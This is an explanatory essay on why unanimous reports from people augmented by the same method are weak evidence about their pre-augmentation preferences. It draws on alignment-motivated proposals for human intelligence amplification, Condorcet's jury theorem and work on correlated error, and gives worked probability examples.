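# Why agreement among people augmented by the same method is weak evidence

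## Augmented people, original preferences and the appeal to agreement

Human intelligence augmentation, or amplification, is the deliberate attempt to improve people's ability to think, using methods such as drugs, brain implants, genetic changes, training or software. A small group of writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence wants it particularly to produce smarter researchers for AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably act on what people want. These writers expect the problem to become deadly with superintelligence, meaning an AI that outthinks the best humans at nearly everything, and they doubt that today's researchers can solve it.

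If smarter people do take over that work, everyone else will have to take some of what they report on trust. That includes reports about what humans wanted before anyone else changed their preferences, which nobody can look up. It is hard to judge how much agreement among several enhanced people confirms such a report, though others may be inclined to treat it as confirmation.

No strongly augmented person exists yet. Truthdig's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes three startups that want to edit human embryos, one of which closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out. So nobody has studied what strongly augmented people report about their earlier preferences. The available evidence comes from philosophy, formal work on group judgement, and much milder interventions.

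### The case for smarter researchers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a halt to the development of superintelligence, make the case for augmentation on the book's website, in *Why would making humans smarter help?*. They think alignment looks solvable, but that humans aren't capable enough for their belief that they have a solution to be good evidence that they do. They compare this to the alchemists, who kept mistaking the feeling of knowing how to turn lead into gold for actual knowledge. They argue that handing the job to an AI wouldn't avoid this problem, because there is no ground truth (answers that people already know to be right) to train it on, and no way to check what it proposes. People one or two steps beyond Einstein might catch themselves rationalising, and reach the point where they expect a clever idea to work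 only when it does.

The argument for trusting augmented people is that humans come "pre-aligned", because augmented people would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else, and the smartest people alive already share the basic prosocial motives of the rest. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a call for collaborators, adds that humans have some chance of telling which other humans are actually kind.

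Yudkowsky and Soares make this claim only about modest enhancement. They concede that a power grab is a reasonable worry, but expect it to be manageable if the people start out visibly altruistic, their intelligence rises slowly, and they work in an institution with good incentives. They also want AI development stopped first, since the augmented researchers would need years or decades. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith attributes the same order, a pause and then enhanced humans, to the leadership of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. He too gives inherited human motives as a key attraction.

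Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician, spent seven years at MIRI and concluded that he was not smart enough to solve the problem. He doesn't think anyone else is either, according to Mother Jones' *Creating baby geniuses to thwart the AI threat?* (2026). He now campaigns for embryo editing through the Berkeley Genomics Project, which he founded in late 2024. His survey, *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), sets the target at seven standard deviations above the mean in cognitive ability, which he estimates is one person in a trillion. Few of the methods it covers come close. Editing genes in adult brain cells might add two or three standard deviations on optimistic assumptions. Implants that connect distant brain areas would probably need more than a million connections, and current ones provide fewer than ten thousand. He is most hopeful about germline engineering,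 which means growing a baby from a cell with a favourable genome.

He worries most about the effect on values of brain emulation, which means scanning a brain, simulating it on a computer, and then improving the software. He thinks "value drift", in which a human-like mind ends up with altered or alien values, is a much greater risk there than with the other approaches. The structures beneath the cortex carry a lot of what people value, but they are more varied in their physiology than the cortex, so modeling them accurately takes more scientific work. He expects engineers to copy what they can and fill in the remaining details by trial and error, and a patch that makes the emulation run well may not preserve what the person cared about.

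Carlsmith lists emulation among the routes that keep human motives, but he defines it as emulation faithful enough to preserve motivations, which mostly resolves the apparent contradiction. It remains unclear whether anyone would reach that standard and how they would know. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's survey sees the same problem in the whole programme, arguing that the hard part of alignment is scaling up intelligence while holding preferences fixed, and that this is still necessary when the intelligence is human.

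A more radical objection is that humans have no special access to human values. On this view, the morals that people most want an AI to absorb come largely from culture and language, and inborn drives like self-preservation and the appetite for status often conflict with them. A better brain would then give its owner no privileged access to those values. Most past societies would have seen present-day values as a serious decline, while people today tend to see progress. Deciding between them would require knowing what those societies would have come to value if things had gone differently, or having a standard independent of both sides, and we have neither. Augmented people's values could change just as much, and they could be just as pleased with the result. Someone could stipulate that whatever augmented people end up valuing is correct by definition, but then it's hard to see why the same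 shouldn't apply to an AI.

This seems right for civilisations over centuries, but less obviously so for a single person over a few years. That person has memories, a history of choices and perhaps a diary, which presumably provide some evidence of their original preferences.

### What the earlier person wanted

An *augmentation method* is any procedure meant to improve a person's thinking or self-knowledge, such as a drug, an implant, gene editing, mental training or software. An *original preference* is what a person wanted, or would have wanted, before the augmentation changed them. A *panel* is a group of augmented people who all answer the same question.

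In a hypothetical case, twelve adults receive the same implant. A year later, investigators ask each whether, before the operation, they would have wanted an AI to run the government if it did the job better than politicians. All twelve say yes.

Few people have thought hard about government by AI, so a person's original preference is partly a matter of what they would have wanted after thinking it over in their old frame of mind. For people whose parents chose germline engineering, it is entirely hypothetical, because they wanted nothing before their genomes were edited. They can only estimate what an unedited version of themselves would have wanted, or what ordinary people want. Panel members who remember being unaugmented would therefore have to come from methods that work on adults, rather than from germline engineering, the method Benson-Tilsen favours.

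Augmented people would have to remember their original preferences with the brain that the method changed. The online essay *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, which concerns people enhanced through brain–computer interfaces, draws a parallel with clinical depression. A depressed person wants to enjoy the things they used to enjoy, and can't. They may remember accurately that they loved playing the piano, but they no longer feel drawn to it, so it is difficult for them to judge how much they would once have given up to keep playing. An augmented person might likewise remember valuing privacy and still misjudge how much of it they would have traded for safety. Worse, the method might alter the memory itself without the person noticing.

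The essay's main hope is that people can use introspection to guide how their values change, and that they get better at this as they get smarter. This may be partly right. But if an augmentation method also changes how people read their own minds, it alters the faculty they would use to notice changes in their values. The essay raises the question of what sort of interface could greatly boost cognition while keeping introspection intact, but offers no good answer until more is known about how neurons learn.

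Past behaviour has a different weakness. It shows only what someone chose from the options available at the time. A man who never voted may have been contented, cynical or busy, and his record would be the same in each case. Nobody in the invented panel had ever chosen between human government and a superintelligent one. There may not even be an existing preference for behaviour to reveal. Kanwal and Tran argue in *Constructive Alignment* that preferences are not fixed targets and that people construct them through interaction, especially with technologies that adapt to their users. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) uses the term "performative target shift" for cases where AI systems change the preferences people use to evaluate them. Neither work deals with enhanced brains, but augmentation raises the same difficulty more directly, since it acts on the person who will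 later do the judging.

Records made before the operation are better evidence of original preferences because they don't change afterwards. Investigators can compare answers to a questionnaire from the week before with new answers to the same questions. But the questionnaire covers only what somebody thought to ask, in the vocabulary of the time, so somebody has to interpret the old answers to apply them to a new question. If the augmented people do this, their interpretation is what needed checking. If unaugmented people do it, they may be unable to follow the considerations that made augmentation seem worthwhile.

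With software, we could also keep the old version of a mind and ask it about the change. A commenter under *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* suggests something close to this for self-modifying minds, which would leave a previous version behind to analyse the modified one, with the power to roll back the change. That could help with emulations, which have a reputation for value drift. It would not help with the first step, from brain to computer, unless the original person survived the scan and could answer too. The method isn't available for living brains, because nobody knows how to save and restore one.

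So there is no ground truth to check augmented people's reports against on the questions where those reports would matter most. Yudkowsky and Soares made this complaint about handing alignment research to an AI, and it also applies to augmented humans on the question of original preferences.

### Twelve people who say the same thing

Any of the twelve implant users might be confused about their former self. Nobody can check one user's account, so it is natural to compare it with the others. If each user were confused in a different way, it would be surprising if they all gave the same answer. This reasoning is sound, but only if their errors are independent.

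*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* contains a version of the appeal to agreement. The essay suggests that cohorts could reduce the risk of "a sole human superintelligence going in some weird direction", either because that person's quirks amplify themselves or because they have no peers to talk to. That seems plausible, since both problems affect a single person. It's less plausible for attractors, another danger the essay raises, which are patterns of thought that a mind slides into and doesn't easily leave. One of its examples is reduced empathy for outsiders, a tendency it traces to the genes of most humans. If all the members of a cohort slid that way, they would give each other no reason to worry. The essay offers no tools for attractors that are harder to predict. Its suggestion is also about keeping enhanced people stable, and treating a cohort's agreement as evidence about what its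 members used to want would be a further step.

Benson-Tilsen comes closer to an outright appeal to agreement. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (HIA is human intelligence amplification), he imagines a large number of people who are obviously smarter and better informed than today's AI researchers, almost all of them saying that artificial general intelligence must not be built. He thinks this would make it harder for researchers to keep up their morale and carry on. He titles the section "Proof by Intimidation", so he is hardly claiming that this would be a proof, and he is discussing the danger of AI rather than anybody's original preferences. But he expects augmented people to work out the danger "~automatically / ~independently", as if the two were nearly the same, when they can differ greatly. If a method led everyone who used it to a conclusion automatically, a thousand users would reach it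 without consulting each other, and their number would add very little evidence.

He raises the problem himself in the companion piece, *HIA and X-risk part 2*. He writes that a large early cohort might grow into a cohesive community with "more correlated failures", and that by speaking in unison its members "might check each other's flaws less". The piece is a deliberately wide search for reasons against his own project, and he says he doesn't actually believe many of them as stated, but this one seems worth keeping.

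Thermometers from the same batch show what "correlated" means here. Someone buys five of them and hangs them in a room where the true temperature is 20 °C. They read 21.8, 22.1, 22.0, 22.3 and 21.8. The small differences between them are *random error*, which makes some readings a little high and others a little low, so averaging tends to cancel it out. The average is 22.0, which is still two degrees too warm because the factory calibrated the whole batch two degrees too high. This is *shared error*, and averaging doesn't reduce it. Adding fifty more thermometers from the same batch would make the average more precise but still two degrees too warm.

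Two quantities are *correlated* when knowing one helps to predict the other. For a buyer who knows nothing about the factory, the errors of these thermometers are correlated, because a buyer who discovers that one reads high should expect the others to as well. The readings would have clustered just as tightly if the calibration had been perfect, so the buyer learns nothing about the calibration from their agreement. A glass of melting ice would reveal the error, since its temperature is 0 °C and the thermometers would show about 2 °C. There is no such test for what the twelve people would have thought about government by AI before they were augmented.

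People augmented by the same method can come to agree in three ways that don't depend on their being right. The first is a *shared artifact*, where the method pushes everyone towards the same report whether or not it is true, much as a manufacturing fault can make a whole batch of thermometers give the same wrong reading. The second is *shared selection*, where the organisers chose similar people, or those who felt differently left the programme or weren't counted. The third is *mutual influence*, where panel members persuade one another or all follow the same admired colleague.

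## What a panel's agreement can show

When all twelve implant users say they would have wanted an AI to run the government, each is describing who they were a year ago. Their answers are therefore about twelve different people, like readings from thermometers in twelve separate rooms. They are repeated readings of the same thing only if the claim concerns a preference that humans share, for example that people in general would have wanted government by AI once they had thought it over.

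Agreement is much stronger evidence when people report on one common preference than when each reports on their own. Suppose each report is right four times in five, people's errors are unrelated, and an investigator starts with even odds. If ten people agree about a single common preference, the odds that they are right are about a million to one. If they report ten unrelated personal preferences, each report is still only 80% likely to be right, because the other nine have no bearing on it. The chance that all ten are right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

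Real preferences mostly fall somewhere in between. People resemble each other, so what Ben wanted is some evidence about what Ana wanted. But even if everyone on the panel wanted something, it doesn't follow that humans in general wanted it. Anyone who relies on that broader claim has to argue separately that people had a common preference.

### Agreement among people who used to differ

Suppose investigators had asked ten people before the operation whether they would want government by AI, and five had said yes and five no. A year later, all ten say they would have wanted it all along.

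Perhaps the implant revealed a hidden common preference. The five who said no may have been repeating what their friends thought, until the implant helped them think clearly enough to see that they had always cared more about competent government than about who provided it. Or perhaps the implant made all ten friendlier to machines, and they now mistakenly believe they always felt this way. We would expect the new agreement under either explanation, so it is little evidence for one over the other.

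The old answers help a bit more. If all ten people shared one preference all along, five of them misdescribed it before the operation, which is easier to believe for some questions than for others. People can easily be wrong about what they would want from a kind of government that nobody has seen, but it would be much stranger if half of them had been wrong about whether they enjoyed their children's company. So new agreement deserves more suspicion when it overturns well-informed old answers than when it concerns something people had barely considered.

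### When agreement counts as evidence

Evidence supports a claim only to the extent that it is more probable if the claim is true than if the claim is false. The *likelihood ratio* is the first probability divided by the second. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is useless. A ratio of 4 multiplies the odds by four, so an investigator who starts at even odds ends at four to one, or a probability of 80%.

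The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* sets out the classic case for agreement, which the philosopher C. I. Lewis gave in 1946. He imagined fairly unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each could have told so many different false stories that they would hardly ever settle on the same one by chance. So their agreement can make a story probable even when each witness alone does little to support it.

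Lewis held that each witness must have some initial credibility. The philosopher Laurence BonJour disagreed, and thought that independence was enough. Erik Olsson proved in 2002 that Lewis was right, at least if independence means *conditional independence*, where the reports are unrelated once the truth is held fixed. This is because the likelihood ratios of conditionally independent reports multiply, and a worthless report has a ratio of 1, so any number of worthless reports has a combined ratio of 1. If an augmentation method destroyed people's access to their original preferences, a thousand users would be as uninformative as one. Nobody has shown that strongly augmented people would do better than this, so "right four times in five" is a generous assumption made for the sake of argument.

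A shared artifact limits the strength of evidence from agreement even if we grant that assumption. Call the claim X, and let *s* be the probability that the method makes everyone report X, true or not. The probability that the panel unanimously reports X is then at least *s* if X is false, and at most 1 if X is true. The likelihood ratio of unanimity therefore can't exceed 1/*s*, however many people are on the panel and however reliable they would otherwise be. If an investigator gives the artifact a 10% chance, the ratio can't exceed 10. Reaching 100 would require lowering that chance to 1% or less, and asking more people who use the same method won't lower it.

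### The arithmetic of a unanimous panel

The real ratio is usually well below this ceiling. Suppose that, without an artifact, each person reports a common preference X with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. Suppose also that, with probability *s* = 0.1, the method makes everyone report X.

A panel of *n* people can then become unanimous in two ways. There may be an artifact, which has probability *s*. Or there may be none, and *n* people happen to report X separately, which has probability (1 − *s*) × 0.8ⁿ if X is true and (1 − *s*) × 0.2ⁿ if X is false. Adding the two ways together for each case and dividing gives the likelihood ratio of unanimity:

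(*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.8ⁿ) ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.2ⁿ)

For ten people, the numerator is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.107, or about 0.197, and the denominator is 0.1 plus less than a millionth. The ratio is therefore about 2.0, whereas ten independent reports would give 4¹⁰, or over a million. For the twelve implant users, the ratio would be 1.6.

| People who all report X | No artifact (4ⁿ) | *s* = 0.001 | *s* = 0.01 | *s* = 0.1 |
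|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 64 | 57 | 29 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 249 | 32 | 3.9 |
| 10 | about 1 million | 108 | 11.6 | 2.0 |
| 20 | about 1 trillion | 12.5 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

With *s* at 0.1, three matching reports of X are better evidence for it than one, but twenty are weaker evidence than either. The first few reports help because they make coincidence unlikely. One person might easily report X by mistake, but the probability of three people independently doing so is only 0.008. After that, the main remaining way for the panel to be wrong is the artifact, which further reports of X can't rule out. A larger panel is also less likely to be unanimous without an artifact. If X is true and there is no artifact, each person still has a one in five chance of failing to report it, so all twenty would report it only about 1% of the time, whereas an artifact would produce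 twenty matching reports every time.

If the investigator starts from even odds on X, the probability of an artifact rises from 10% to 30% after three matching reports, 67% after ten and 95% after twenty. The investigator's confidence in X is 84% after three reports but falls to 66% if seven more people say the same. Ignoring those seven reports would be a mistake, because they are the best evidence that something is wrong with the method.

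People usually trust witnesses more when they agree. *A defense of Columbo (2010)*, an introduction to probabilistic reasoning in forensics, describes a case in which a second witness confirms the first, raising the probability that the first told the truth from 85% to 95%. This inference is right when the witnesses' faults are independent, but if one fault could affect them all, their agreement can make it more likely that the fault is present.

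Agreement is even weaker evidence about personal preferences. Suppose that ten people's original preferences were unrelated, each as likely to be for X as against it. If only Ana reports that she had wanted X, the probability that she did is about 75%, allowing for the same 10% chance of an artifact. If the other nine then report X as well, the probability falls back to about 50%. Without an artifact, ten unrelated people would all report X only about once in a thousand times, so the investigator should now be 99% sure that there is one, in which case Ana would have reported X whatever she had originally wanted.

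### Pots and identity parades

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same rise and fall in several different settings. They call the cause a hidden failure state, a rare fault that changes how all the measurements behave. Their simplest example is an imaginary Roman pot, dug up in Britain and made either there or in Italy. A laboratory test of the clay gives the wrong origin 30% of the time. But 1% of pots come from workshops whose process makes the test come out "British" 90% of the time, wherever the workshop was. Confidence that the pot is British peaks after five "British" results, then falls back towards 50% as it becomes more likely that the pot came from one of these workshops.

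Gunn and colleagues' police example uses data from an experiment in which witnesses tried to pick a culprit out of a line-up. Witnesses missed the culprit 48% of the time when he was there, and picked somebody 80% of the time when he wasn't. With six people in the line-up, this gives an innocent suspect about a 13% chance of being picked. Gunn and colleagues then suppose that 1% of line-ups are so badly run that each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. Confidence in the suspect's guilt then starts to fall after three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased in this way, ten matching identifications are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

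The 1% is an assumption, which Gunn and colleagues suspect is too optimistic for real parades. The 10% for augmentation is also invented, because we can't estimate it for a method that doesn't exist yet. "Three people" is therefore not a recommended panel size. The example is more useful for showing that rare faults an investigator might be inclined to ignore begin to dominate after only a handful of matching reports.

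### Changing the assumptions

The artifact in the worked example always pushes towards X. If it were equally likely to make everyone affirm or deny X, it would produce a unanimous "yes" only half as often, and the ratio would rise to 8.9 for three people and 2.9 for ten. On an open-ended question, where an artifact might push everyone towards any of twenty answers with equal probability, it would produce agreement on a given answer only a twentieth of the time, and Lewis's point about the marbles would regain much of its force. But I expect real effects on the brain to favour some answers over others. An implant that made people comfortable with machines wouldn't push them equally towards every possible opinion about government by AI.

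A defender of augmentation might reply, much as defenders of mystical experience do, that the shared effect pushes people towards the truth because the method lets everyone see something they couldn't see before. To include this in the formula, suppose the artifact still has probability 0.1, but makes everyone give the same answer, which is correct four times out of five. The ratio now reaches about 21 for four people, which is much better, but then falls towards 4 as the panel grows. A huge unanimous panel would be worth about as much as one ordinary reporter, because all its members would in effect be repeating a single reading. Gunn and colleagues describe an equivalent case in which 80% of the pots from the faulty workshops are British, and confidence settles at 80% instead of 50%.

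They also consider a fault that weakens the test without making it useless, in which case a large enough panel does help. Suppose people under the artifact report X 95% of the time if it is true and 90% of the time if it is false. The ratio falls from 6.8 for three people to 3.7 for seventeen, then climbs to about 15 for fifty. Investigators can rely on this climb only if they know that the two percentages differ. If both were 90%, the ratio would not climb, and investigators without access to the truth would have trouble telling the two situations apart.

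For a single question, investigators who don't know *s* can use their average estimate of it, because the probability of unanimity changes linearly with *s*. This works as long as their uncertainty about the method is unrelated to whether X is true. Somebody might be 90% sure that *s* is 0.01, but see a 10% chance that the method is terrible and *s* is 0.91. Their average is 0.1, and most of it comes from that 10% chance. A unanimous panel should therefore change their confidence in X exactly as much as it would if they were certain that *s* was 0.1.

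The result depends more on how hard the question is. If everyone would almost certainly recognise the truth, a working method should produce unanimity, so unanimity isn't suspicious even in a large panel. With individual reliability of 99.9%, ten matching reports have a ratio of 9.9, almost at the ceiling of 10. Some original preferences may be this easy to report, such as having wanted one's children to survive, but it is surely harder to report what one would have wanted from a superintelligent government.

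### One dissenter, or several

If an artifact makes everybody report X, one person not reporting X rules the artifact out. Nine out of ten people reporting X then gives a ratio of 4⁸, or about 65,000, while all ten reporting it gives a ratio of 2.0. With *s* at 0.1, a panel of four or more people with one dissenter is stronger evidence for X than a unanimous panel of the same size.

Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* uses the same formula to explain a rule in the Talmud that a defendant went free if every judge of a capital court voted to convict. In Dewan's model, *s* is the probability that some power has captured the court and made all the judges convict. A single dissenting vote then strengthens the case against the defendant, because it shows that the judges were free to disagree and that almost all of them still found the defendant guilty. Gunn and colleagues think the rule shows surprising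 statistical sophistication, but the passage they quote gives a different reason for it, which is that the court must delay its sentence in the hope of finding new points for the defence. They may be giving the ancient judges too much credit, but the arithmetic is sound whatever the judges' reason was.

The assumption that an artifact affects everyone is doubtful for augmentation. Drugs and implants don't work equally well in everybody, so even a strong artifact might leave a few people unaffected. Suppose it makes each person report X with probability 0.95 instead of 1. One dissenter out of ten is then compatible with an artifact, and the ratio for nine out of ten drops from 65,000 to 8.7. That is still stronger evidence for X than unanimity, which has a ratio of 2.6, but the best evidence is now a panel where seven people report X and three don't, with a ratio of about 104. A few dissenters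 support X because the artifact would rarely produce so many, but additional dissenters start to be evidence against X itself.

*Consensus versus Unanimity*, by Dellsén, addresses a similar problem, in which experts may simply have gone along with the majority. He assumes that without such groupthink, experts would almost never come close to agreeing on a false theory. Near-unanimity is then stronger evidence than unanimity if it is a better sign that the experts judged a true theory for themselves rather than engaged in groupthink. In his example, a layperson knows that a majority of a hundred experts accept a theory and gives groupthink a 1% chance. The theory gets its strongest support when 95 experts accept it, and acceptance by all hundred is only about as convincing as acceptance by 86. He restricts the argument to questions that experts could plausibly get wrong, so unanimity among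 geographers is no reason to doubt that the Earth is round.

This doesn't mean that a panel's organisers should hope for a token dissenter or arrange one. Dissent is informative only if a sound method would be more likely to produce it than an artifact would. If organisers encouraged somebody to object because a nine-to-one result looks more credible than a ten-to-nil one, the objection would not be evidence about the method.

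### What disagreement reveals

Disagreement can expose an unreliable method even when nobody knows the right answer. If ten people split six to four over a common preference, at least four of them are wrong. Investigators can't tell which reports are wrong, but they know that at most 60% are right. Agreement doesn't set a minimum on how many reports are right, since all ten could be wrong.

This makes disagreement good evidence against ambitious claims. Suppose someone claims that an implant makes its users 99% reliable about what humans originally wanted, and that their errors are independent. If so, a panel of ten would split six to four only about twice in a million trials, so one such split would be very strong evidence that the claim is false. A unanimous result would fit the claim well, but it would fit an artifact of the implant at least as well.

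The test works only if there is one correct answer for everyone. If Ana reports that she used to want government by AI and Ben reports that he didn't, both may be right. Investigators therefore can't treat a unanimous panel as evidence of a common preference and then attribute a divided panel's answers to personal differences. If they would have accepted ten matching reports as measurements of the same preference, they have to either count four mismatches as errors or admit that there may have been no common preference.

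Dellsén (2018) argues in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus* that disagreement among experts on some issues gives outsiders a reason to trust them where they do agree. If the implant users still quarrel about taxes, religion and how to bring up children, the implant hasn't made them think alike about everything. That makes a general artifact less likely, but it doesn't make a narrow one less likely. An implant that only made people trust machines would leave those quarrels intact and still produce twelve matching answers about government by AI.

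Keeping the users apart would not solve this either. *The Value of Independence between Experts* (Wright 2024) distinguishes experts who decide autonomously from experts who have different perspectives. It argues that both kinds of independence make a mistaken consensus less likely because they allow a wider variety of criticism. Twelve implant users who have never met would have the first kind of independence, but they would lack the second if the implant gave them all the same new perspective on machines.

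## Independence in Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual mathematical basis for trusting a view because many people hold it is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published in 1785. It concerns a group that decides by majority vote between two possible answers, only one of which is correct. Anyone who treats agreement among twelve implant users as much better evidence than the judgment of one is relying on something like this theorem.

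The theorem has two premises. *Competence* means that every voter has the same chance of being right, and that this chance is above one half. *Independence* is the conditional independence from Olsson's proof: once we know which answer is right, learning one person's vote doesn't help us predict another's. If both premises hold, the majority's chance of being right rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty.

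Suppose each voter is independently right with probability 0.8. In a group of three, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right about 90% of the time. This rises to 94% with five voters, 98.8% with eleven, and 99.9% with twenty-one.

In a large group, the majority can be very reliable even if each member is only slightly better than chance. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) calculate that if 100,000 voters are each independently right 51% of the time, their majority is right with probability 0.99999999987. They don't believe that real electorates are anywhere near this reliable, and they attribute the unrealistic result to the assumption that voters are independent.

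### Jurors who see the same evidence

Suppose the wind blows an innocent man's hair to the scene of a crime, and every juror believes the hair could only be there if he had been there himself. Adding jurors seems unlikely to help him, although Condorcet's theorem implies that it should. Dietrich and List (2004) use this case in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* to explain where the theorem goes wrong.

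They draw causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Condorcet's theorem corresponds to this one:

truth → each juror's vote

A *common cause* is a single factor that affects several people's votes and so makes them correlated. In this diagram the truth is the only one. It is also the *latest* common cause, meaning that nothing else the jurors share lies between it and their votes. That would be realistic if each juror inspected the scene from a different angle and found a separate clue, and if every extra juror brought a new clue. But jurors in a trial hear the same witnesses, and the law usually forbids them to use anything they learned elsewhere. The diagram for a trial is therefore:

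truth → shared evidence → each juror's vote

Votes that don't influence each other become independent once we hold their latest common cause fixed. In a trial, that cause is the evidence, so holding only the truth fixed isn't enough. Dietrich and List illustrate this with an observer who knows that the defendant is guilty and sees the first ten jurors vote to acquit. The observer should conclude that the evidence is badly misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit too. If the votes were independent given the truth, the first ten wouldn't help predict the eleventh.

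Dietrich and List then redefine a juror's competence as a better than even chance of reading the evidence as an ideal observer would. The ideal observer makes the best possible use of the evidence but doesn't know the truth, so misleading evidence misleads this observer too. As the jury grows, its majority becomes almost certain to match the ideal observer's reading. Adding jurors therefore corrects individual misreadings, but the majority's chance of being right approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading.

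The same limit applies to how confident anyone should be after the verdict. Suppose the evidence points the right way 90% of the time, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. If the prior probability of guilt is 50%, a unanimous "guilty" from an enormous jury raises it to 90%. If the prior is 10%, the same verdict raises it only to 50%. A court that requires a 95% probability of guilt could not convict in either case, and Dietrich and List point out that a jury of ten million wouldn't change this.

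### Where the method belongs in the diagram

For a panel of augmented people who report on a common human preference, the corresponding diagram is:

original preference → what the method shows people → each person's report

This applies best when everyone relies on the same output of the method. For example, twelve people might all use one software reconstruction of what humans wanted, based on an archive of old letters and surveys. If the reconstruction is wrong, all twelve can read it carefully and still learn only what it contains.

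Implant users are in a slightly better position, because each has their own memories. They resemble jurors who each found a separate clue but examine it through the same kind of lens. Their diagram has two arrows into each report:

original preference → each person's report ← effect of the implant

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a similar case, in which several doctors run separate tests for a virus on the same patient, whose physiology might make all the tests unreliable.

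Dietrich and List report that in earlier models, where voters also had an extra common cause such as a school of thought, large groups still approached certainty as long as their votes weren't too highly correlated. So in the second diagram, twelve people with good separate memories might still be reliable as a group if their implant only ever added a little shared noise. But if the implant sometimes leads most of its users to the wrong answer, the majority will be wrong on those questions however many separate memories went into it.

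### Four kinds of independence

Keeping people apart isn't enough to make them independent in Condorcet's sense. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks its economic advisers, late in 2007, whether a recession is coming, and prevents them from talking to each other. The advisers have still all seen bank balance sheets that look healthier than they are, they interpret them with the same theories, and the same bad weather may be giving them all headaches. Isolation stops one adviser's opinion from influencing another's, which is useful against opinion leaders, but it leaves these common causes in place.

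*Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) distinguishes four notions of independence by what an observer holds fixed. The table assumes that no report influences another.

| What the observer holds fixed | When the reports are independent | Twelve implant users |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | When they have no common cause at all | Not independent, since the truth and the implant both affect the reports |
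| The truth (Condorcet's premise) | When the truth is their only common cause | Not independent, since the implant is another |
| All common causes | Always | Independent, once the implant's effect is fixed |
| The truth and all common causes | Unless the reports, or their private causes, help determine the truth | Independent for a common preference, but not for some claims about the panel itself |

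Holding all the common causes fixed gives the notion of independence that is easiest to defend. But a jury theorem needs people to be independent in whether they are *right*, and this follows only if the observer also holds the truth fixed. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore use the fourth notion, which holds both fixed, for their own theorem.

They illustrate the exception with two agents, each watching a different suspect. The suspects will meet if and only if both leave home at noon. Suppose the first agent reports that they will meet, but we know they didn't. The first suspect presumably left home, so the second must have stayed in, and the second agent probably reported that there would be no meeting. The two reports were independent until we learned whether the suspects met.

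"All twelve of us used to want government by AI" has the same structure, because each person's old preference affects both their own report and whether the claim is true. If we know that the claim is false, learning that Ana did want government by AI makes it more likely that Ben didn't. Jury theorems are therefore a more natural fit for claims about a preference that people had in common.

### A panel that cannot exceed 80%

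Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a revised theorem in which a *problem* is a question together with its correct answer and everything that affects more than one person's response to it. A problem is easy if each person is more likely to be right than wrong about it, and hard if each is more likely to be wrong. Large groups are almost always right about easy problems and almost always wrong about hard ones.

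Their competence premise allows for hard problems, which people are more likely to get wrong than right, but requires easy ones to be at least as common. There must be at least as many problems that people get right with probability 0.6 as problems they get right with probability 0.4, and likewise for 0.7 and 0.3 and every other pair that sums to 1. Under this premise, larger groups do at least as well as smaller ones but remain fallible. As the group grows, its chance of being right approaches the share of problems that are easy plus half the share that people get right with probability 0.5.

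Suppose an augmentation method leaves each person with a 0.8 probability of being right on 80% of questions about original preferences. On the other 20%, the method misleads people, and each has only a 0.2 probability of being right. One person is right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. The majority in a panel of eleven is right 98.8% of the time on the first group of questions and 1.2% of the time on the second, or about 79% overall. Adding more people cannot raise the majority's overall accuracy above 80%.

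An investigator who knew that people were right 68% of the time, but wrongly assumed they were independent, would expect a majority of eleven to be right 90% of the time and a majority of 101 to be right more than 99.9% of the time. In fact, the panel's accuracy would level off long before it had 101 members, and the only way to raise that limit would be to make the method mislead people on fewer questions.

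Unanimity adds little in this example. About four in five people agree on an answer whether the question is easy or hard, so the size of the majority doesn't indicate which kind of question it is. If the claim starts at even odds, a vote of seven to four in its favour makes it 79% probable, and a unanimous vote of eleven makes it 80% probable.

In the earlier example of an artifact, unanimity was a warning sign because a broken method produced more agreement than a working one. Here, a broken method produces as much agreement as a working one. If a method's failures left people confused and divided, strong agreement would be reassuring. So investigators can't interpret how much a panel agrees without some idea of how people answer when the method fails, and nobody has that yet for strong augmentation.

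### How much correlation is too much

Dietrich and Spiekermann count Krishna Ladha's papers from the 1990s among the most systematic work on correlated votes. Ladha showed that common causes typically make people's votes correlated even when nobody influences anybody else, and proved versions of the jury theorem that hold despite some correlation.

The amount that is safe depends on how reliable the individuals are. Let *p* be the probability that each person is right. The correlation between two people is 0 if one being right has no bearing on whether the other is, and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. Cantelli's inequality, a standard result about how often an average falls far below its expected value, then gives a safe limit. In a very large group, the majority is at least as reliable as one member if the average correlation is no higher than

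((*p* − ½) ÷ *p*)²

For people who are right 80% of the time, this limit on correlation is about 0.14. It drops to 0.07 at 68% and to 0.03 at 60%, so it allows hardly any correlation among people who are only slightly competent.

Above this limit, a majority may still do better than its members, but the amount of correlation alone doesn't determine whether it does. In the 80% example the correlation is 0.26, over the limit of 0.07, and larger panels still do better. A second method leaves people right with probability 0.92 on half of all questions and 0.44 on the other half. Each person is again right 68% of the time, and the correlation is again 0.26, but the majority behaves differently.

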